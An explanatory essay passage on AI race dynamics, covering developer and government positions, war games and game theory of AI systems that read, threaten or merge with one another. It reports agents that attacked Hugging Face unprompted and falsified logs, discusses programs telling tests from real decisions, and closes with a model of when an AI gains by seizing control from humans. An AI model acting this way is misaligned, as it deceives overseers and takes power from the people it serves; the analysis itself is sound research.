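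If one escaped AI is enough to destroy everyone, that is a powerful argument for a single project. But if the other systems could contain it, several projects might be safer. Suppose each of five AIs has an independent 5% chance of escaping control, and a disaster happens only if at least three escape. The chance of disaster is then about 0.1%, compared with 5% for a single project whose failure nobody else could contain. Similar training methods would make the failures less independent and reduce this benefit. With several projects, developers could also learn from early failures.

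Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) discusses a narrower version of the choice. Merging Western projects would reduce racing between them, though teams inside the merged project might still compete. Regulation could also restrain the projects if they stayed separate. Competition can improve safety too, when companies examine one another's systems or try to look more responsible than their rivals.

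The effect on the race with China is less clear. Pooling computing power could give the United States a larger lead and more time to pause later. But China might centralize its own projects in response. A government that had created a single project to beat China might also find it politically harder to stop. A single project would have fewer systems to protect from theft and more money to protect them, but it would be a more attractive target.

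Forethought is very uncertain, but its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Fewer independent experts would be able to notice abuse, such as AI systems secretly loyal to a few leaders, and a small group could more easily seize permanent control. The merged project could have formal checks and balances, but its leaders might ignore them once they had enough power. A worldwide singleton would avoid a race with China if China joined, but the danger of abuse would be greater because no outside power could resist. A singleton could also impose mistaken values everywhere, while several powers could try different ways of living.

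Critics of a world with several powers reply that it may not last, because one power could grow until it dominated the others, though they could unite against it. Suppose the leader has 40% of all resources and grows by 20% a year, while the others grow by 10%. In less than five years, the leader will have more than all the others combined, so a coalition has to slow the leader or speed up its own growth before then.

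Competition could also change what the powers do with their resources. Suppose one group of AI systems spends some of its income on helping people and grows by 18% a year, while another group that starts at the same size reinvests everything and grows by 20%. The helpful group's share of their combined resources falls from 50% to 30% after 50 years and 16% after 100. A tax on both groups could pay for the help without putting either at a disadvantage, but someone would have to be able to collect it from the strongest power.

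Supporters of several powers need some rules that no power can break, and supporters of a singleton need limits on its authority, so the two sides' proposals become more alike as each tries to answer the other's main objection. Forethought describes a central project limited to initial training and safety testing and required to share its models with competing companies. It also suggests keeping several projects but requiring them to get a central body's approval before trying to train a much more capable AI.

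An international body with similar powers, limited to the most dangerous AI work, is probably the better goal if a single escaped AI could destroy everyone. If other systems could contain the damage, the case for keeping several independent powers is stronger. Those powers would also accept this arrangement more easily, because each could resume development if another cheated. If they joined a singleton, they would give up that protection before knowing how the new authority would behave.

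## How have developers and governments acted on their expectations so far?

OpenAI was founded partly out of fear of who might control AGI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. The founders announced the company that December.

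Altman was choosing his best response to what he expected others to do. He saw almost no chance that everyone would hold back, so staying out would only have left AI development to Google. But he treated everyone else's behavior as fixed. A new laboratory gives the existing ones another competitor to worry about, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, an extra team usually makes disaster more likely.

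Musk was more alarmed, writing in 2016 that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because he thought it wanted one mind to rule the world. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* reports that he also feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders. In the race models' terms, his enmity was close to 1, because he thought a rival's success would be a disaster even if its AI worked exactly as intended.

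Competing with Google turned out to be expensive. According to OpenAI, its founders realized in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars' worth of computing power. That July, co-founder Ilya Sutskever expected hardware spending to grow exponentially every year, but thought less than $10 billion of hardware would ultimately be enough to build AGI.

The founders were soon arguing about who would control any AGI they built. In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want such control, but they thought his conduct in the talks showed otherwise. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that they also questioned Altman's reasons for wanting to be chief executive. Futurism's *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good*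 quotes their reminder that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an AGI dictatorship.

This was a commitment problem inside one organization. Musk's assurance meant little to his colleagues if the structure let him change his mind later. People who had set out to prevent a singleton now worried that their own project would create one.

Private emails are usually better evidence of what people expected than public statements, but Musk and OpenAI were opponents in court, and each had a reason to publish the messages that helped its case. Readers also can't fully separate fear from ambition in the emails, because a founder who wants to win and one who fears a rival winning will both try to finish first.

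### Anthropic's reasons for competing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes his company's strategy as a middle way. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to build carefully, succeed commercially and make safety something companies compete on. He calls this a race to the top.

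Whether Anthropic's strategy makes the race safer depends on whether rivals copy its precautions or only its speed. If they copy only its speed, Anthropic has added one more fast competitor. Anthropic encouraged this by predicting an uncatchable lead in its old pitch deck.

Amodei has also written about whether one power or several will dominate. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the performance of leading American models at lower cost. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this made restrictions on chip sales to China even more important. If China could get millions of chips, he expected a bipolar world in which both countries had powerful AI. He doubted that the balance would last, because China could put more talent, money and attention into military uses of AI and might take a commanding lead. If China couldn't get the chips, he expected a unipolar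 world, at least for a time. ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes the passage.

Anthropic later published two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028. It argued that democracies must lead in AI and that they mainly needed to avoid wasting the advantage they already had, especially in computing power.

Amodei treats a lead by another American company as a commercial problem and a Chinese lead as a danger to the world. Officials in Beijing can read his essays and see a leading American developer asking its government to keep China from catching up. A country that is behind has reason to resist such a permanent loss of power.

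Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A small advantage in AI models doesn't obviously bring military domination, because manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. Bauschard also asks why we should assume the United States would still control AI that became powerful enough to outweigh all of those factors.

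His last question is the hardest for Amodei to answer. Someone can consistently fear both losing to China and losing control of AI, but the first fear is a reason to speed up and the second is a reason to slow down. In his September 2026 plan, Amodei tries to address both.

### What a conditional promise reveals

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei each favored a pause if every competitor would pause too. Their statements don't show whether they were in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, because developers in either could honestly say the same. The two games differ only in what a developer does once it is sure its rivals have stopped and it could still race.

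A developer that has already decided to race has a reason to recommend restraint, because it can race alone if its rivals believe it and pause. Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and it binds nobody. Cheap talk can still help two developers that want to coordinate, but a listener can't tell from the wording whether a call for a pause is sincere.

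In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, summarizes their letter as claiming that the companies are close to fully automating AI research and development, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that having the option to pace it is a good response.

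The employees can't bind their employers, and they asked only for the ability to slow down, which a government could build and never use. Still, the letter may have changed expectations a little. In the earlier example with several types of developer, a modest drop in the share set on winning was enough to let most of the others pause. For an executive who thinks every other laboratory is full of committed racers, a long public list of worried employees at those laboratories is evidence to the contrary.

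IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability gains and prepare ways to verify them.

### Amodei's plan and his rivals' replies

In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. He compared studying them to doing human psychology on bacteria. By September 2026 he had changed his mind, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being instructed to. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

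His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access similar to an employee's, so they can check its training as well as its finished models. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

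Anthropic committed only to accepting the evaluators. This is the safest step for a company to take alone because it loses little if its rivals refuse to follow. It could also shorten the monitoring lag, which is why Fudenberg and Koh suggest a similar measure. But the commitment doesn't specify how fast Anthropic will develop AI. It showed competitors that Anthropic was willing to be monitored, which is weaker evidence than a promise to slow down, with evaluators able to check whether Anthropic kept it.

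Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all quickly backed the proposal, and that Altman said OpenAI would let in independent evaluators too. Altman's reply is the most informative of the three because a general endorsement doesn't bind a company, while evaluators with real access might expose one that broke its word.

Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. This is closer to an assurance game, because in a true prisoner's dilemma each company would keep racing even with that assurance. The difference matters because a company that thinks its rival is in a prisoner's dilemma will see no point in reassuring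 it.

Martin also finds a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that somebody will eventually invent any possible technology. He says this is why the companies speak of pacing rather than an indefinite pause. Altman expressed much the same belief to Musk in 2015.

Commercial interests make all of these statements harder to interpret. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. According to Martin, investors gave them a strong incentive to keep going, and AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale. If that is the reason, OpenAI put off raising money for the sake of safety, but a company might also want to delay a sale when the market is falling.

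In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Amodei called for restraint while his company was winning. Anthropic had recorded two consecutive profitable quarters and was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf argues that the industry should not be left to regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

A leader can gain from a slowdown, depending on its form. Suppose one company is at 100 on a capability scale and another is at 80. If a rule lets each gain 10 points a year, the follower stays 20 points behind for as long as the rule lasts. If the rule instead sets a ceiling of 110, the follower, moving at the same pace, catches up in three years. Amodei's second step is to limit the rate of progress, the form that favors the company in front. He may not have chosen it for that reason, since it also fits his stated aim of giving safety research time to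 keep up.

Trailing companies endorsed the plan too, which suggests that self-interest isn't the whole explanation, but they also gain if the leader slows down. Every company can therefore support pacing in general, but their interests will probably diverge once they have to write the rule.

Some supporters want to slow only the release of new models. An opinion article, Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), compares AI to medicine, where laboratories keep developing compounds but cannot sell one until it has passed safety tests. This would protect the public from badly tested products, but companies would still race to build new models internally, and the time between building a model and deploying it would grow. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that delay makes a secret sprint profitable, so companies that delayed releases would depend even more on evaluators who could see unreleased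 models.

### Slowing down while staying ahead of China

Amodei says coordinated pacing could gain time without giving up the American lead. Observer reports that he acknowledges a tension between the two aims, and that his proposals include restricting the transfer of advanced chips to China. It also reports that China has voiced concern that the American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated effort to keep it from catching up. Alberto quotes the state-run newspaper Global Times, which accused Amodei of trying to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of global AI governance.

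The Chinese suspicion is reasonable given what the proposal says. If one side asks for both restraint and a lasting advantage, the other can't tell whether the restraint is meant to prevent a disaster or to protect the advantage, though Amodei may sincerely want to do both.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal, in which the United States would give up throttling in exchange for pacing. The threat could work if it made racing alone less attractive to China. But by itself it would not make China more confident that the United States would hold back too, and it might make China less confident by confirming that Washington wants to keep it behind.

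ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions whether the United States needs a deal. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not draw on American models and methods. ChinaTalk calls this reliance "drafting", a cycling term for riding close behind another rider to save energy.

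If Chinese laboratories depend on the leader this much, slowing the leader would slow them too. ChinaTalk considers a case in which American companies hold back each new model for an extra six months. Chinese laboratories would lose about six months' worth of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink the United States' lead, but perhaps by less than people expect, because each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If each step takes ten times as much, a company that gives up half its chips loses only about 30% of a step.

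Whether this is enough for Amodei's purposes depends on how much Chinese laboratories slow down. Suppose American companies worked at half speed for two years, which would delay their most advanced models by one year, the lower end of what he asked for. Chinese laboratories start 6.5 months behind, so at their present speed they would catch up after 13 months. At three-quarters of that speed they would need 26 months, and the United States would get its extra year without losing the lead.

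ChinaTalk's estimates therefore suggest that holding back alone for a while is less dangerous, so the United States would need less confidence that China would do the same. In an assurance game where holding back alone is worth as much as a mutual race, any chance that the rival will also hold back is enough to make holding back the better choice. But nobody has observed how Chinese laboratories behave without an advancing leader to follow, and they might put more effort into original research.

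### What Washington and Beijing have done

Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Someone who means this literally thinks the gain from racing while others hold back is enormous, and would race even if sure that China had stopped. The remark could also be a bargaining tactic, since admitting that he would accept mutual restraint might reduce Trump's leverage.

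His government nevertheless agreed to talk. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official statements, which match almost exactly, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese government wrote "AI". Because both governments published their versions, each knows what the other has acknowledged. Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

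The incident channel addresses a real risk of misjudgment. According to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If something similar happened to a Chinese hospital or power station, officials in Beijing might mistake an accident for an attack. A prompt explanation from Washington could help if those officials believed it.

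Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how severe an incident must be before one government notifies the other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. These measures would not tell either country how fast the other was developing AI. They might reduce the danger of an unwanted war without slowing the race.

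Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship would allow. He believes the United States is ahead, but China is near enough to think it can catch up. This only partly fits Stafford and Trager's model, in which deals are possible when the gap is moderate, but a laggard that is almost level may prefer to risk competing rather than make a deal.

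In a speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the United States and China to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he warned against illusions about the countries' differences. Shared testing methods would help both countries even if neither ever slowed down, so an agreement to exchange them is weak evidence of their willingness to hold back.

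On November 16, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule. Three days later, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* contrasts this with Trump's speech at the accompanying Asia-Pacific summit, where he urged caution but said the United States would oppose any "globalist" regulation of AI.

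Bessent reported the clearest result, telling the broadcaster CNBC on November 20 that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports him as saying that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese statement that Rediff quotes is more general and mentions only preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Bessent also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips. It is unclear whether officials held the promised round of the AI dialogue as a separate session.

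The understanding might make an accidental war less likely, but it doesn't limit how capable either country's AI becomes. It is also hard to verify, because an outsider can't easily see whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it. The two leaders meet often, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. George Chen, a consultant quoted by the newspaper, thinks the countries may begin with easier subjects such as farm trade to build trust. Regular meetings also give each side more chances to reward or punish the other's behavior, which can sustain cooperation between rivals without an enforcer.

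### Acting out the race

War games let people act as decision-makers and respond to one another, which written statements cannot do. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising held between September 2020 and July 2024.

The basic version of the game has four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn represents about two years. In a turn, each team divides its research effort among AI projects and chooses up to two policy actions, some of which it can keep secret. The teams choose without seeing one another's decisions, and a facilitator then works out the results, often with dice. The most advanced projects lead to "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each team can win in its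 own way, but all of them can lose together. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 of the 43 sessions included some people working or training in AI development or governance.

In the facilitated sessions, teams representing technology companies almost always raced when research was public. They told governments that safety mattered, then often neglected it until the end. Facilitators asked teams in almost every session whether they wanted to delay deploying transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, and no team ever did.

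Several teams often reached transformative AI on the final turn of the game, so the result was multipolar. Each team then rolled dice to determine whether its system was safe, and one unsafe system was enough for a bad ending. In quite a few sessions, the country that was behind, usually together with its company, attacked the front-runner to stop it. Only a few groups agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator then secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with large research resources chose to cheat.

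Some groups paused before reaching the most advanced systems, while there was still time to check that AI was safe, and this frequently led to a good outcome. The contrast between these early pauses and the final turn resembles the disagreement between Fudenberg and Koh and Tan. Early in a session, a team can still respond to a rival that cheats, but once somebody deploys transformative AI, there may be no later turn in which to respond.

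The facilitators became more worried about war. They concluded that a good ending often required agreements guaranteeing each state's autonomy after the race, because a state that expected to lose its independence felt justified in attacking. They also noticed that building up military power visibly could be less destabilizing than building up cyber power, which teams could conceal.

These observations illustrate the earlier arguments, but they are poor evidence of how likely any outcome is. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of the players' actions and co-wrote the study. They had written reports for only 17 of the 43 sessions, and mostly describe events as happening "often" or "in quite a few games", without counts. To organize their recollections, a colleague who had not run any sessions had each of them list answers separately before they grouped the answers.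 This reduced their influence on one another at that stage, but they had already been exchanging experiences for years.

The rules produced some of the racing. The designers deliberately made AI advance faster than they expected in reality, and had companies race ahead unless governments acted early. Players also knew that the session would end, so a team on the last turn had little reason to protect its reputation or fear retaliation. Real leaders rarely know when their dealings with rivals will end, and they have far more to lose. Even if the 43 sessions were independent, the absence of any delay would show only that such delays probably happen in less than about 7% of sessions under these rules.

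The players' behavior also reflects how they expect governments to act. Teams playing China tended to take safety seriously and cooperate closely with their company. But most players came from Europe and the United States, so this is evidence of how they imagine China rather than of how Chinese officials would behave.

Role-play is better at finding possibilities than at measuring them. A session can reveal that an agreement doesn't cover what to do if a model is stolen, or that players who sincerely fear a disaster will still risk one when time runs out. To learn whether inspections reduce cheating, researchers would have to run the same scenario with and without them, using different groups and enough runs to compare the results. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator told teams how easy it would be to cheat, so a drop in cheating after players had built a strong inspection system would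 partly reflect the designers' assumptions.

### Which game the record fits

The record of the leading American companies fits an assurance game somewhat better than a prisoner's dilemma. Their leaders describe a disaster that would hurt all of them, and Altman matched Amodei's offer of evaluators instead of exploiting it. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma might also accept evaluators, hoping that they would lead to rules binding everyone. The companies have not yet faced the situation that would show which game they are in, where evaluators confirm that every rival is keeping to an agreed speed and one company could still pull ahead.

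American policy toward China looks more like a prisoner's dilemma. Chip restrictions reduce American companies' sales, so they are stronger evidence of what Washington wants than a friendly statement at a summit. They show that Washington will accept lost sales to stay ahead, although a government in an assurance game would do the same if it thought China was certain to race.

Xi's calls for coordination are harder to interpret. China is behind and would gain from American restraint, so he has reason to make them whether or not he intends China to hold back too. The agreements on incidents and military decisions don't help show whether he does, because two countries determined to win would still want to avoid fighting over a malfunction.

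## What changes when AI systems themselves predict one another?

AI systems may be able to give rivals more direct evidence that they will hold back than government leaders can, because a rival can read the program that makes a system's decisions. If companies or states let AI systems choose for them, each system could check what the other would do before acting. That can make cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. It can also reward a system that commits itself to a threat before analyzing its rival.

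### Programs that read each other

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each side gets 3 if both pause and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 4 and a side that pauses alone gets 0. Each side could instead submit a computer program that receives the text of the other side's program and then chooses for it. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers a program that pauses if the other program is identical to it and otherwise races. If both sides submit this program, both pause and get 3. If one side submits anything else, the other side's program races, so the side that switched gets at most 1. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium because neither side gains by switching programs.

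Very unequal bargains can be program equilibria too. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each side at least the payoff it could secure if the others did their worst, which is 1 here. For example, A might always pause while B races half the time, which gives A an average of 1.5 and B 3.5. A still does better than it would if B punished it. Reading each other's programs therefore lets the two sides keep a bargain, but it doesn't determine which bargain they choose. If they submit programs written for different bargains, both race.

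Cooperation is also fragile when programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. Two programs with the same purpose would race against each other if they differed by a single variable name, and developers in different countries are very unlikely to write identical code by chance. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a world of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. A program could carry a list of acceptable partners, but someone would have to decide in advance which programs belonged on it.

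Simulating the other program seems more flexible, but if each simulates the other, neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that has a small probability, say 5%, of pausing without running a simulation, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. The chain of simulations then ends after about 20 levels on average. Two such programs always pause when they face each other, while a program that always races gets an average payoff of only 1.15 against one of them.

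### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues used logic instead of copying. Their program, FairBot, pauses only if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will pause against it. Arithmetic is enough because logicians can encode statements about programs as statements about numbers. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can race while FairBot pauses.

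When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on the other's, so both pausing and both racing look consistent with their rules. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, determines which outcome occurs. By this theorem, whenever the axioms can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", they can also prove the statement itself.

Let P be the statement that the first FairBot pauses, and Q the statement that the second one does.

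1. Each program pauses if it finds a proof that the other will. So if P has a proof, Q is true, and if Q has a proof, P is true.
2. If P and Q both have proofs, both are therefore true.
3. A proof of the combined statement "P and Q" also provides a proof of each part.
4. So if "P and Q" has a proof, it is true. The axioms are strong enough to prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms then prove "P and Q" itself. Both programs find the proof, and both pause.

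The programs can use different programming languages and even somewhat different axioms. A real program can't search for proofs forever, but the argument also works for programs that check every proof up to a certain length, if the limit is high enough.

FairBot pauses even against a program that always pauses, and so gives up the extra point it could win by racing. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot adds a second test, pausing only if it can also prove, from slightly stronger axioms, that its opponent would race against a program that always races. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but races against any program that always pauses. Such a program could easily exploit a developer that promised to pause whatever its rivals did.

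The choice of default matters even more. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study CupodBot, a program that pauses unless it can prove that its opponent will race. Two CupodBots with enough time to search for a proof race against each other, even though their rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's. The five steps above still hold with "pause" and "race" swapped, so Löb's theorem yields a proof that both will race. Against a version of FairBot with the same limit on proof length, CupodBot pauses while its opponent races. Pausing by default can therefore turn out worse than demanding proof that a rival will pause, even when the rival also pauses by default.

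### Changes that nobody can see

These results require each side to see the program that will actually run. Duclaux and colleagues consider a case where each side sees less, and could always replace its program with another that looks the same to its opponent but makes a different choice. Reading programs then achieves nothing. If the programs don't choose at random, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, which in a prisoner's dilemma means a mutual race. Testing a program from outside doesn't help either if the program can tell a test from a real decision.

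In experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, programs usually cooperated more when they knew more about each other, except in some narrow ranges where they knew little. The researchers took eight programs, including CupodBot and a version of FairBot, calculated how each would do against the others, and simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread. When the programs could read each other fully, every simulated population ended in complete cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. The outcome depends partly on which programs the researchers include. With a larger set of ten, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation.

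### The race to commit first

Being able to predict a rival can also be a disadvantage. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other can predict that only swerving will prevent a crash. A driver who couldn't see this would be harder to pressure into swerving.

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that AI systems could fall into the same trap. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of a resource. If neither makes a threat, each takes 50. If one commits to fight unless it gets 80, the other does best to accept 20. If both commit, they fight and get nothing. If an AI thinks the chance that its rival has already committed is below 60%, it does better to commit without looking than to wait and see. If each commits 60% of the time, neither can gain by changing,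 but they fight in 36% of cases and average only 32 units each.

Which AI wins depends on how much each has learned about the other when it commits, so the one that commits earlier doesn't necessarily win. An AI that learns of its rival's commitment while still deciding has a reason to give in, so both have a reason to commit before they learn or think very much.

Even AIs that only want to protect themselves can end up at war. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. Suppose they are dividing 100 units of electricity, and the second AI can use at most 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives each AI 50 units. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could hope for, which is about 67 units for the first AI and 33 for the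 second. If the first AI has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the second to the Nash solution, they demand about 117 units in total, and each sees the other as making an unfair demand that it has committed to punish.

Kokotajlo argues that even a superintelligent AI wouldn't necessarily foresee this in time, because foresight takes time and an AI that keeps thinking may lose out to one that has stopped. He accepts that people seldom carry threats through to a ruinous fight, but an AI might bind itself for life by changing its own code, which people can't easily do. He wasn't certain that the problem would be serious.

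The argument is strongest for AIs that care only about the consequences of their next choice. An AI with a firm policy of never rewarding threats would give its rivals no reason to threaten it, however early they moved. But the AI and its rivals would still have to agree on what counts as a threat, which the AIs with different ideas of fairness failed to do. A delay before any commitment took effect could let them withdraw incompatible demands, if they could enforce the delay.

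### Making a fight less costly

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements as a way to limit the damage without deciding who should give way. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, and sometimes better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the idea goes back to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016. In that version, an AI that feared threats against its data centers might come to care just as much about some worthless object. A blackmailer could then threaten the object instead, and nothing valuable would be lost if the threat were carried out.

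*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) develops renegotiation, a method for programs that can read each other. The programs work out what their original strategies would lead to, then move to an outcome that is better for both, if there is one.

Suppose the two AIs from the previous example agree that, if both have committed to demanding 80, they will take 10 units each instead of fighting. If they keep committing 60% of the time, their average rises from 32 to 35.6. However, a clash now hurts them less, so each has a reason to commit more often. Once they commit 75% of the time, neither gains by changing again, and their average has fallen to 27.5, below the 32 they had before the agreement. The agreement helps only if both AIs keep bargaining as though a clash still meant a fight.

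In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) considers safe Pareto improvements unusually robust because the two sides don't have to agree on what is fair, and neither loses bargaining power. But he warns that AIs, or the people supervising them, might make commitments that rule such improvements out, or weaken the other side's incentive to accept them. Finding an improvement may also be difficult. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) show that in some settings just deciding whether one exists is computationally hard.

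The practical work is at an early stage. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes a February workshop on how AI companies could make these improvements more likely. Outside participants thought the basic concepts needed more clarification and that researchers should test models for clearly harmful bargaining behavior.

### From two powers to one by merger

Two AIs that can predict the result of a war have a reason to avoid it and share what it would have destroyed. Suppose AI A and AI B are contesting 100 units, and a war would destroy 30 of them and leave the winner with the other 70. If A has a 60% chance of winning and B has 40%, A can expect 42 units from fighting and B can expect 28. Any division that gives A between 42 and 72 units, and B the rest, leaves neither worse off than fighting would. If they share the 30 saved units equally, A gets 57 and B gets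 43.

Human rivals might fail to see this because both are too optimistic. If each side put its own chance of winning at 75%, each would expect 52.5 units from fighting, so no division of 100 units would satisfy both. AIs that could inspect each other's forces and plans would be less likely to disagree by that much.

The AIs could divide the 100 units and stay separate, or they could merge. In a merger, both would hand everything to a new AI that pursued both sets of aims, perhaps weighting A's at 57% and B's at 43%. This would create a singleton without either AI defeating the other.

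The merger runs into the commitment problem if one side disarms first. If B did so, A could take all 100 units instead of accepting a 57% share. To prevent this, the new AI would have to gain control of both sides' resources before either could use them against the other. A and B would both need to check the new AI's program and confirm that it was the one running. Each would also have to be sure that the other hadn't kept a secret copy of itself or hidden weapons. If such cheating were impossible to detect, the result that Duclaux and colleagues proved suggests that reading the program wouldn't help. Transferring resources in small steps would reduce what either side could gain by stopping halfway.

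*The polarity problem* raises the danger that a leader accepts concessions and attacks anyway. A successful merger would also remove this danger, because no separate leader would be left.

Two AIs that can make a commitment firm enough to merge can probably also commit to a lasting division. Better prediction therefore makes war less likely but doesn't determine whether one power or several will remain. A merger would free the resources each AI uses to guard against the other, and neither would have to worry about the other growing faster. But if the merged AI had a flaw, nobody would be strong enough to correct it, so cautious AIs might prefer to stay separate.

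Either bargain protects only those who could have fought. In the example, A and B concede to each other because each could win a war. People with no chance of winning would have nothing to bargain with, and would depend on at least one of the AIs caring about or obeying them.

### Humans and an AI as the two players

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when an AI would leave people in control. In his model, the AI is indifferent to human welfare. Each period, it earns one unit of reward and faces the same probability that humans will shut it down permanently. The AI can instead seize control. It then loses that period's reward and a further one-time amount, but nobody can shut it down afterward.

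Suppose an AI values each period at 99% of the one before, and the chance of shutdown is 1% per period. The AI can expect about 50 units if it cooperates, and 99 minus a one-time loss if it seizes control, so it does better to seize control if that loss is below 48.75 units. An AI that discounts the future more heavily, valuing each period at 90% of the one before, does better to seize control only if the loss is below 3.74 units, even with a 10% chance of shutdown per period.

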